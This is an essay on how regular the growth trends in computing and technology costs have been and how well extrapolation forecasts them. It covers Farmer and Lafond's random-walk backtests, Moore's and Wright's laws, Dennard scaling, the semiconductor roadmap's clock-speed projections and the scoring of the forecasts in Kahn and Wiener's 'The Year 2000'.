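# How regular the trends in AI compute, data and algorithms are, and how far they let anyone forecast what AI will do

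## Inputs, outputs and how to test an exponential trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by measuring how fast it has grown and assuming it will keep growing at the same rate. The best-known example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI researchers apply the method to the computation used to train models, the data, and the efficiency of training methods, all of which have grown many times over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how organisations such as Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do, track and extend these series. The review also notes that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, because it assumes continuity.

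A forecast based on a trend can fail because the trend changes, or because the trend continues but doesn't determine what people wanted to know, such as which tasks a machine will do or how much it will add to a country's output. Telling these failures apart requires defined terms and a standard for how much error to expect while a trend continues normally.

### From compute to economic effects

The inputs to AI development are compute, data and better algorithms. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Developers count text data in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a new method matches an old result with half the compute.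 Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A developer with four times last year's compute and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

The inputs yield a chain of outputs, from a model's loss to its capabilities. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to compute, model size and data. Users care about capabilities rather than loss. Researchers measure capabilities on downstream tasks, which are any tasks other than predicting the next token, such as answering exam questions or solving programming problems. A standard set of these tasks is called a benchmark.

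A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) traces this problem to the limited range of difficulty in any one benchmark and combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's score of this kind. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers often plot such measures only for frontier models, which can mean either the most capable models at their release or the most compute-intensive ones. These two groups may not be the same.

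Capabilities lead to uses, and uses lead to economic effects such as revenue and productivity. Each link needs its own evidence, because a forecaster may know next year's training compute to within a factor of two and still have no idea which jobs the resulting model will do.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. If it starts at 1 and grows 5x a year, it reaches 5, 25, 125 and 625 over four years. On an ordinary graph, the early years look flat and the last looks steep. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same numbers lie on a straight line. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. For 5x growth, that is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months.

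Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a constant growth factor becomes a constant yearly step. The average step is the series' drift, and the standard deviation of the steps is its volatility. A cost with a drift of −0.50 falls by 39% each year, to 0.61 times its previous level.

Logarithmic charts make forecasting errors look small. On an axis that spans ten orders of magnitude, a miss by a factor of three takes up about a twentieth of the height. So a straight-looking line is weak evidence of a good forecast. Better evidence comes from a backtest, in which the analyst forecasts from a past date using only the data available then and compares the forecast with what happened.

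### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in such a test ought to be. They studied the unit cost of technologies, and they described its movement with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Each year's log cost is the previous year's plus the drift and a random shock.

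The more common practice is to fit a regression line to the data and treat each year's deviation as separate noise around it. If a shortage pushes a price 20% above its trend, a forecaster using the regression line expects the price to return to the line the next year. In a random walk, the 20% increase persists and later shocks add to it, so the price can move far from its old trend line without any change in the underlying rate. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

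The forecast is the latest value plus the average past step multiplied by the number of years ahead. That average depends only on the first and last data points, because the values in between cancel out.

With τ for the number of years ahead and m for the number of yearly changes in the data, the expected squared error of the log cost is:

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the τ yearly shocks still to come, each of which adds K² to the variance. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second term, τ²/m, comes from having to estimate the drift. An average of m noisy steps has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. Beyond that point, the uncertain drift adds more to the variance than the shocks do. In a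 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the shocks contribute 20K² and the uncertain drift contributes 80K².

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K, so Farmer and Lafond replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. With five yearly changes, this doubles the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, and with ten it adds about 29%.

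### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond assembled cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, beer and milk. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 technologies whose cost had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each one, they used every possible starting year, estimated drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by the estimated volatility so that they could pool the errors from all the technologies and compare them with one theoretical curve.

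Errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, up to 20 years ahead, as the plain formula predicted, but the formula accounted for only about half of the squared error.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the shortfall to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year. They added a parameter, θ, for the part of last year's shock that carries over into this year's. With θ = 0.63, which they chose for its fit, the predicted errors match the observed ones well at nearly every horizon. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the weighted average was only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value as too small to explain the errors. They say that, with series this short, they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The backtest therefore supports the rule for how errors grow with the horizon, but the overall size of the errors was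 fitted to the data. The plain formula's interval needs to be about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

Among the 6,391 forecasts, those from neighbouring years share most of their data, and long series supply far more forecasts than short ones. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial copies of the whole dataset and ran the same test on each, which gave them the range of errors to expect. They also checked that giving every technology equal weight produced much the same results.

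When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the data window from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if drift and volatility stay constant. If rates of improvement had changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few series are long enough to test this.

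### A worked example: the price of a transistor

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, where K is volatility. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87). It gives a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology improving at 0.10 a year, and 0.40 for one improving at 0.50. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. Their two guesses are that technological investment involves a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

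The cost of a transistor falls fast, with a drift of −0.50, but its volatility of 0.24 is lower than the line implies. Suppose a forecaster estimates exactly those two values from ten yearly changes and wants the cost ten years ahead. The median forecast is ten steps of −0.50, or −5 in logarithms, which is a fall of about 148x. For the error, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/10 = 20, and multiplying its square root, 4.47, by 0.24 gives a standard error of 1.07. A 95% interval under Student's t with nine degrees of freedom extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the median, which is 2.43 in logarithms, or a factor of 11.3. The forecast is therefore a fall of between 13x and about 1,700x.

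This ignores autocorrelation. Accounting for it with θ = 0.63 raises the factor from 11 to about 25 in either direction, so the interval runs from 6x to about 3,700x. More history narrows the interval. With all 37 yearly changes in the transistor record, the plain formula gives a factor of 5.7.

The table repeats the calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's values for drift and volatility. The last two columns use the plain formula with ten yearly changes and a ten-year horizon.

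| Technology | Drift per year | Volatility | Median change in cost | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | falls 1.2x | 1.2x |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | falls 2.7x | 4.6x |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | falls 148x | 11x |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | falls 90x | 47x |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | falls 4,400x | 4,400x |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | rises 3.7x | 9x |

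The DNA sequencing row is nearly useless as a forecast because its interval runs from no fall to a fall by a factor of about 20 million. An interval that wide is also very hard to prove wrong, so an outcome inside it is only weak evidence that the forecasting method works. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014. Every later count up to 2018 fell inside their intervals, but that success covers only four years.

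The transistor forecast is more precise than the solar one when the error is measured in years. At a drift of −0.50, a factor of 11.3 is about five years of progress, so a forecaster predicting the year of the 148x fall should allow very roughly five years on each side. The factor for solar modules is only 4.6, but at their slower pace that is fifteen years of progress. When a trend is fast, a forecaster can therefore date a large change fairly well even if the level of the quantity is very uncertain.

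### Time or effort

The random walk uses time as its only explanatory variable and doesn't account for why costs fall. Researchers in this field call any such rule "Moore's law", whatever the technology. The main rival is an older rule, Wright's law. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, found in 1936 that cost drops by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Under this law, progress depends on production experience, so a factory stops improving when it stops producing.

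Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. The differences between rules were small, and forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies, so knowing which technology is being forecast helps a forecaster more than choosing the right rule.

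The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. If cost falls exponentially with time and cumulative production rises exponentially with time, cost must also fall by a fixed fraction per doubling of production. The two laws become the same line with a different horizontal axis. For transistors, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated a cost drift of −0.498 and a growth rate of 0.582 for cumulative production. The ratio is −0.86, close to the directly estimated Wright's law exponent of −0.85, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 44%.

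Lafond and colleagues also explained why real data rarely separate the two laws. Production fluctuates from year to year, but a running total smooths the fluctuations, so cumulative production looks like a steady exponential even where yearly output does not. In their backtest on 51 technologies, the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better, but Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the true future production. Real forecasters don't have that figure, so they must forecast production before they can use Wright's law to forecast a calendar date.

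The choice between the laws matters when growth in effort changes. During an investment slump, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. The backtests cannot settle which is right, because production seldom fell in these data. Lafond and colleagues also stress that production and cost are clearly correlated, but that causation is unproven. The same doubt applies to AI's inputs, because their growth has to be funded.

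### Whether more sophisticated methods do better

Richer models have mostly not produced better forecasts so far. Nagy and colleagues had to drop a rule that combined time with cumulative production because it fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for advances at the technological frontier. Its baseline forecasts used four predictors drawn from the history of each frontier. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the ranking of likely advances worse in most of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, and advances given higher probabilities happened less often than predicted.

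S-curves, another popular refinement, start out exponential and flatten towards a ceiling. According to *Beyond S-curves* (2022), their errors are mostly comparable to those of a simple time-series baseline, but for a minority of emerging technologies the percentage error is about a hundred times larger. This is plausibly because early data contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

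Expert judgement has done worse than simple trends in at least one direct comparison. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested structured expert surveys and four trend-based methods against the 2019 costs of energy technologies. The trend-based intervals contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. All the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. A European Commission summary, CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, reports that 2019 costs were below the median forecasts for five of six technologies, possibly because climate policy and markets had changed the underlying trend. Farmer and Lafond saw the opposite bias in their longest forecasts, so there is no standard correction.

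*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from large energy-economy models of the yearly fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. The modellers call these outputs projections, not forecasts, but governments use them to plan. A forecast from 2010 that applied Wright's law came much closer to the actual fall.

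### The technologies left out

The main objection to all this is that the 53 technologies are the ones that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose fall in cost was not statistically significant. They tested this on each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the start of the record would not have had. The original 66 were already a selective sample, because the data came largely from published studies of falling costs. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their own dataset, which overlaps heavily with this one, probably has "a strong sample bias". Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, and that only a select group improves exponentially.

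Farmer and Lafond say openly that they selected technologies that were improving. Trends may also change suddenly, and their data contain several clear structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in the rate of a trend. They neither modeled nor removed these breaks, so the measured forecast errors already include their effects. They conclude that such breaks are not so large or so common as to make forecasting impossible.

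That answer works well for a technology that slows down for a while but still shows a clear improvement by the end of its record, but it does little for one that stalls early and never recovers. Such a technology would fail the significance test, so the sample would exclude its bad forecasts. The measured errors are therefore best read as applying only to technologies in the improving group.

Nuclear power shows that a new technology does not always get cheaper. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells found their first practical use, on a satellite. From 1956 to 2013 the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity rose, with a drift of +0.13 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. Of the 13 technologies they dropped, only nuclear electricity and crude oil had a rising estimate, and most of the others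 were close to flat. A random walk can have a positive drift, so once some years of rising costs were on record, the method would have projected a further rise. The people who went badly wrong had assumed that a new technology gets cheaper. Farmer and Lafond cite Cooper's finding that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to AI also extends it beyond the data they tested, which were unit costs, such as the cost of a kilowatt-hour. Training compute and training data are amounts, closer to production than to cost. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth, so their formula probably gives intervals that are too narrow for compute and data. It does not apply at all to many outputs, since a score that cannot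 exceed 100% cannot keep growing by a constant factor.

Even where the formula works, it predicts only the series itself. Way and colleagues observe that unit costs in the improving group are predictable, although the particular innovations that lower them are not. The formula also doesn't predict what people will do with the product. For example, a 95% interval for the price of a transistor ten years from now contains no information about what anyone will build with transistors that cheap.

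## Transistor counts and clock speeds, 1965 to today

Transistors became cheap mainly because manufacturers fitted more of them onto each chip. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. His forecast was the first version of Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially for decades. Clock speeds also rose for a long time but then stopped, although the industry had published plans for years of further increases.

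### The forecast of 65,000 components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, counted components, which include resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors. He reasoned that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components, and that number had been roughly doubling every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components in 1975.

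Moore had very little data for his 1965 forecast. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) counts five points on his graph. The first was a single transistor from 1959. The last, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, was a chip with roughly 64 components that Fairchild was preparing to release. Going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, one for each year from 1959 to 1965, and ten more by 1975 would give 65,536. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he hadn't expected much precision and was mostly trying to convince readers that the technology had a future.

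The random-walk formula gives a rough idea of how accurate he could have expected his forecast to be. With the volatility of transistor costs (0.24), six yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the 95% interval is a factor of about 24 either way. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, not component counts, so this is only a guide, but a miss by a factor of five would not have been surprising.

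Moore was one of several forecasters. *Moore on Moore*, a history of Moore's law, describes a 1964 conference at which Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974. Other speakers expected far less, and Moore, who was in the audience, thought the prediction ridiculous. People remember the forecast that turned out well, which makes the method look more reliable than it would if all the forecasts of 1964 and 1965 were on record.

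### Which chips to count

The chip usually cited as the test of Moore's forecast is a memory chip that Intel, the company he co-founded in 1968, was making in 1975. It was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of charge in a tightly packed grid. By Moore's count it had 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted. This was a small miss, since the component count had still grown about 500x, doubling nine times in ten years instead of ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* also gives nine doublings.

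Other ways of counting make the forecast's error larger. Semiconductor Digest notes that the same chip had only 16,000 transistors, a quarter of the predicted number of components. CCD memory was also well outside the mainstream. For chips in general use, the doubling time between 1965 and 1975 was closer to 17 months. At that rate, 64 components would have grown to about 8,500, roughly an eighth of the forecast.

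The later checks also used the most complex chips on sale, whereas the 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Moore argued that the two numbers can't be far apart, because costs climb so steeply beyond the cheapest point. That's reasonable, but it is an assumption. An eightfold range of scores would be too wide for a forecast of next year's sales. The forecast was nearly right if judged by the industry's most advanced chip, with every component counted.

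### The 1975 revision

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip that annual doubling implied for 1959 to 1975 into parts. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these made a factor of 640, leaving about 100 for what he called "cleverness", meaning circuit designs that wasted less of the surface.

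Moore thought that chip area and line widths could keep improving at the same pace, but that cleverer design could add at most another factor of four, because a CCD has almost no wasted space left to remove. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Computer History Museum's *1965* links the lower rate to the growing share of microprocessors, which were less dense than memories, but Moore himself attributed it to one of the three sources of growth running out.

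Moore got the slope about right but the timing wrong. He expected annual doubling to continue for several more years because he knew that Intel was developing CCD memories with four and sixteen times the capacity. Then engineers found that alpha particles from the packaging material were corrupting stored data, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The new memories never went on sale, and the growth rate dropped at once. Moore later blamed his error on "too much information".

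He also noted that he could have done better by trusting his own breakdown. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling about every 21 months, which fits the following two decades more closely than the two-year doubling he announced. Forecasters can gain from listing the factors that produce a trend. In this case, the list could show that the rate of growth was about to fall by almost half, which no one could have seen from five points on a logarithmic chart.

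### One name, several laws

Historians of the industry object to the reputation of Moore's law because its definition kept changing, and each change brought it closer to the facts. In 1965 it described a one-year doubling in the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. From 1975 it described a two-year doubling in the number of components on the most complex chips. By the early 1980s many engineers treated it as a rule about memory chips, whose regular grids made them the easiest to pack densely, and it was later applied to microprocessors again. The popular version, in which computer performance doubles every 18 months, came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who combined the two-year doubling with faster transistors. *Moore on Moore* reports that Moore insisted he never said 18 months.

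Moore's famous graph also has a selection problem. It shows no chips between 1965 and 1968 because Moore could find hardly any products from those years that came close to what factories could then make. Popular articles in the late 1970s reprinted the graph as if it showed chips in general, and readers saw an unbroken line where a fuller sample would have fallen below it.

The objection is right that no single forecast from 1965 held for fifty years. It is much weaker against the 1975 forecast, which Moore published before the slowdown appeared in the data. IEEE Spectrum puts the doubling time for logic chips at about two years from the early 1970s to 2015, and for memory at about 18 months. Because the definition was flexible, almost any doubling time between one and two years could pass as confirmation. Over a decade, that range runs from about 1,000x growth with a one-year doubling time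 to 32x with a two-year doubling time.

### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Moore wrote in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule that engineers now call Dennard scaling.

A switching transistor uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then multiplied by 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, which is about half. Its area also halves, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before. A chip of the same size can therefore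 hold twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, with no extra cooling.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or switching becomes slow. But as the threshold drops, the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows exponentially. IEEE Spectrum dates the problem to the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below 100 nanometres and engineers could no longer make sharp cuts in voltage. The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it.

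With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives a power of 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Designers responded by keeping the clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes per second) roughly constant.

Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, or 37% a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives more than 200 gigahertz for 2015, but clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk.

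Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only when software can divide its work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. So after about 2004, the same growth in transistor counts gave users a different and less dependable kind of improvement.

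Engineers had foreseen the problem. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not scale as desired, and in guidelines published in 1995, he and two colleagues treated it as manageable until about 2004. But nobody could tell whether someone would find a way round it, as had happened with other barriers. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to print features much below 0.18 microns, though he admitted that he and some colleagues had once said the same about one micron. Twenty years later, manufacturers were still using ultraviolet light to print far smaller features, by immersing the wafer in water and exposing it more than once. A known physical barrier is therefore a poor guide to when a trend will end, unless the forecaster also knows that the workarounds have failed.

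### The roadmap's clock speeds

Chipmakers and their suppliers published their expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a regularly updated plan for what each coming generation of chips would require. Its successive projections of clock speed are an unusually clear record of people extending a trend that was breaking down.

| Edition | Projected growth in clock speed | Fifteen years at that rate |
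|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | doubling per generation (about 39% a year) | over 100x |
| 2005 | about 17% a year, through 2022 | 11x |
| 2007 | about 8% a year | 3.2x |
| 2011 | about 4% a year | 1.8x |

The first cut resembles Moore's in 1975. The doubling of clock speed each generation had come from two sources, each contributing a factor of about 1.4. Transistors switched faster, and designers split instructions into more and shorter stages, so the processor did less work in each clock cycle. The 2001 edition explained that the second source would run out because every extra stage adds overhead and a clock pulse can only be so short. Removing that source left the 17% a year that came from faster transistors.

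The remaining growth of 17% a year then stopped as well, because a chip that used its transistors at full speed would overheat. Clock speeds had already stopped rising when the roadmap's 2005 edition projected growth of 17% a year for another 17 years. The 2007 edition was the first whose section on clock speed listed the maximum power a chip can dissipate among the reasons for a slowdown. Its projection of 8% a year was still too high. It started from 4.7 gigahertz and would have reached about 15 gigahertz in 2022.

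The roadmap called these numbers targets and warned that some had no known manufacturing solution, so missing one isn't quite the same as a failed forecast. An industry might sensibly aim for 17% while expecting less, so that suppliers know what to work on. Still, a reader in 2005 who wanted to know how fast computers would be in 2020 had no better official figure, and this one would have been off by roughly a factor of ten.

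### A target, a learning curve or a growing research effort

Many people in the industry say transistor counts stayed so regular, when clock speeds did not, because Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore saying that the law came close to driving the industry rather than just recording its progress. Laws quotes Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, who in 2002 called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". A shared timetable helps because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs at the same time, from companies that can't all talk to one another.

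Competition kept chipmakers on schedule. When memory chips moved from 16 to 64 kilobits around 1980, most American firms tried ambitious new designs and ran late. In earlier years this would have delayed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese firms, which had scaled up proven designs, arrived almost two years ahead and took the market.

But a target can't be the whole explanation. According to Bits&Chips, Moore's article made little impression in 1965, so the annual doubling of the following decade happened before the industry was aiming at it. The same companies, with the same incentives, also set targets for clock speeds in the same roadmap, but clock speeds stalled. A target can help an industry keep up a pace only if that pace is physically possible and affordable.

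The rival explanation is that manufacturers learn from experience. Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues that the cost of switches falls as cumulative production grows, following Wright's law. His trend line runs from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits, so it begins long before Moore's law. *Moore's Law* (2007), a review in *Microscopy Today*, reports figures that fit this explanation. The number of transistors shipped grew by nine orders of magnitude over 34 years, while the cost of each fell by seven. The cost therefore fell by about 42% with each doubling of the number shipped, close to the 44% that Lafond and colleagues estimated.

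The rising cost of nuclear electricity is enough to reject Rhines's claim that the learning curve is nearly a law of nature. For transistors specifically, production kept growing after costs seem to have stopped falling. Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the end of falling transistor costs to 2011. IEEE Spectrum had them falling until about 2015, because the area of a transistor was shrinking by 25% a year while the cost of finished silicon rose by 10%. If the 2011 date is right, learning alone did not keep costs falling for the newest manufacturing processes. But Rhines's curve covers switches of every kind, and their average cost may have kept falling.

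The third explanation is that the industry kept progress steady by rapidly increasing its research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They inferred the number of researchers from research spending and wages. On their reading, each researcher achieved less and less, and progress stayed steady because companies kept adding more of them.

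Equipment prices also rose. When Intel opened its first factory in 1968, Moore recalled, a lithography machine cost about $12,000. By the end of 2023, the Dutch company ASML had shipped Intel a new one for a reported $275 million, according to *Moore on Moore*. On average, the price doubled about every four years, without adjusting for inflation. Later machines do far more work, so the price increase overstates the growth in effort, but it gives an idea of how much a company had to spend to keep up with the trend.

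I find the effort explanation the most useful of the three for a forecaster.

### If spending stopped growing

The explanations have different implications for an industry whose budgets level off. If the regularity comes from a shared target, it should last as long as firms expect their rivals to keep up, and could end rather suddenly once they stop expecting this. The theory does not predict how fast the decline would be.

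If progress comes from learning through cumulative production, freezing yearly transistor output would slow progress sharply but never quite stop it. At the growth rate that Lafond and colleagues estimated, cumulative production doubles every 1.2 years. After a freeze, the next doubling would take about 2.3 years, the one after that 4.5 years, and the next 9.

The research explanation also predicts that progress would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing, because the problems get steadily harder. On the crude assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a doubling that now takes two years would take 36 years with the workforce of the early 1970s.

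Moore himself expected money to determine how fast chips improved. In 1995 he plotted the semiconductor industry's sales against the output of the world economy. Sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the same trend would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that sales growth had to slow, while the cost of factories was still rising exponentially. An exponential trend can thus depend on another trend that has an obvious limit, and a chart of the first won't show that limit.

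### Density and cost in the 2020s

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, the head of Intel, said it was alive and well. Intel's *Press Kit* quotes an executive who is confident that the company will "maintain Moore's Law for the next decade or longer", which is a statement of intent as much as a forecast.

Both men could have been right, because the answer depends on whether price counts. In 2023 Asterisk found that the density of the best chips was still growing exponentially, but that the cost per transistor had been rising since 2011. Moore's original forecast was about the cheapest way to make a component, and by that standard the law had ended more than a decade earlier. Buyers who needed the most computation on one chip, and could pay for it, were still getting denser chips. Graphics processors, the chips on which developers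 train most AI models, were still doubling their operations per second about every two years.

The names of manufacturing processes also can't be used to extend the density trend. *Moore on Moore* explains that labels such as "5 nanometre" stopped matching any physical dimension about two decades ago. On a 5-nanometre chip, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the finest wires are about 36 nanometres apart.

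## Predictions of what computers would be used for

Someone who knew in 1967 that transistors would keep getting cheaper still had to guess what people would do with them. That year the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Later researchers scored the whole list, including the misses, so it is better evidence than the single famous predictions that are often quoted.

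### Scoring the hundred innovations

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that had not happened yet but might, and a 4 a plain error. A 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts were.

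| Four best-rated forecasts | Four worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Inexpensive, high-capacity communication, from local to worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many applications for lasers and masers (their microwave equivalent) | Human hibernation for hours or days |

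The pass mark was so strict that one judge could fail a forecast that the other seven agreed had come true. If seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, its average was 2.125 and it failed. A forecast with one such dissent could pass only if at least one other judge found it remarkable. The score therefore mixes whether a thing happened with how impressed the judges were. The judges also differed greatly on how many of the innovations had happened. Rantanen (2007), who was drawing up a hundred predictions of his own, estimated that only about 20 had happened by 2000.

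Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more. They wrote that at least one responsible expert would call each item very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17% and 83%. He reasons that they must have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%.

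This is a little too strong, since one list can be less likely than another on average without every item being less likely. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener thought most of the items were only likely, at 65 to 90% each. But even the bottom of that range implies about 60 successes. Kahn and Wiener did write that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser applies that disclaimer to the book's broad scenarios and not to a list of things they called very likely, which seems fair.

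### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80% were accurate. The other eight fields included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. No more than 50% of forecasts were accurate in any of them, according to the summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* published by his employer, Bell Labs.

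People can foresee some uses of a technology decades ahead. Albright attributes this to rising capability and falling cost in computing and communication, trends that were already visible in 1967. Rising capability made more complex applications possible. As costs fell, experimenting became cheaper, so more people learned the technology and improved it, which kept the trend going.

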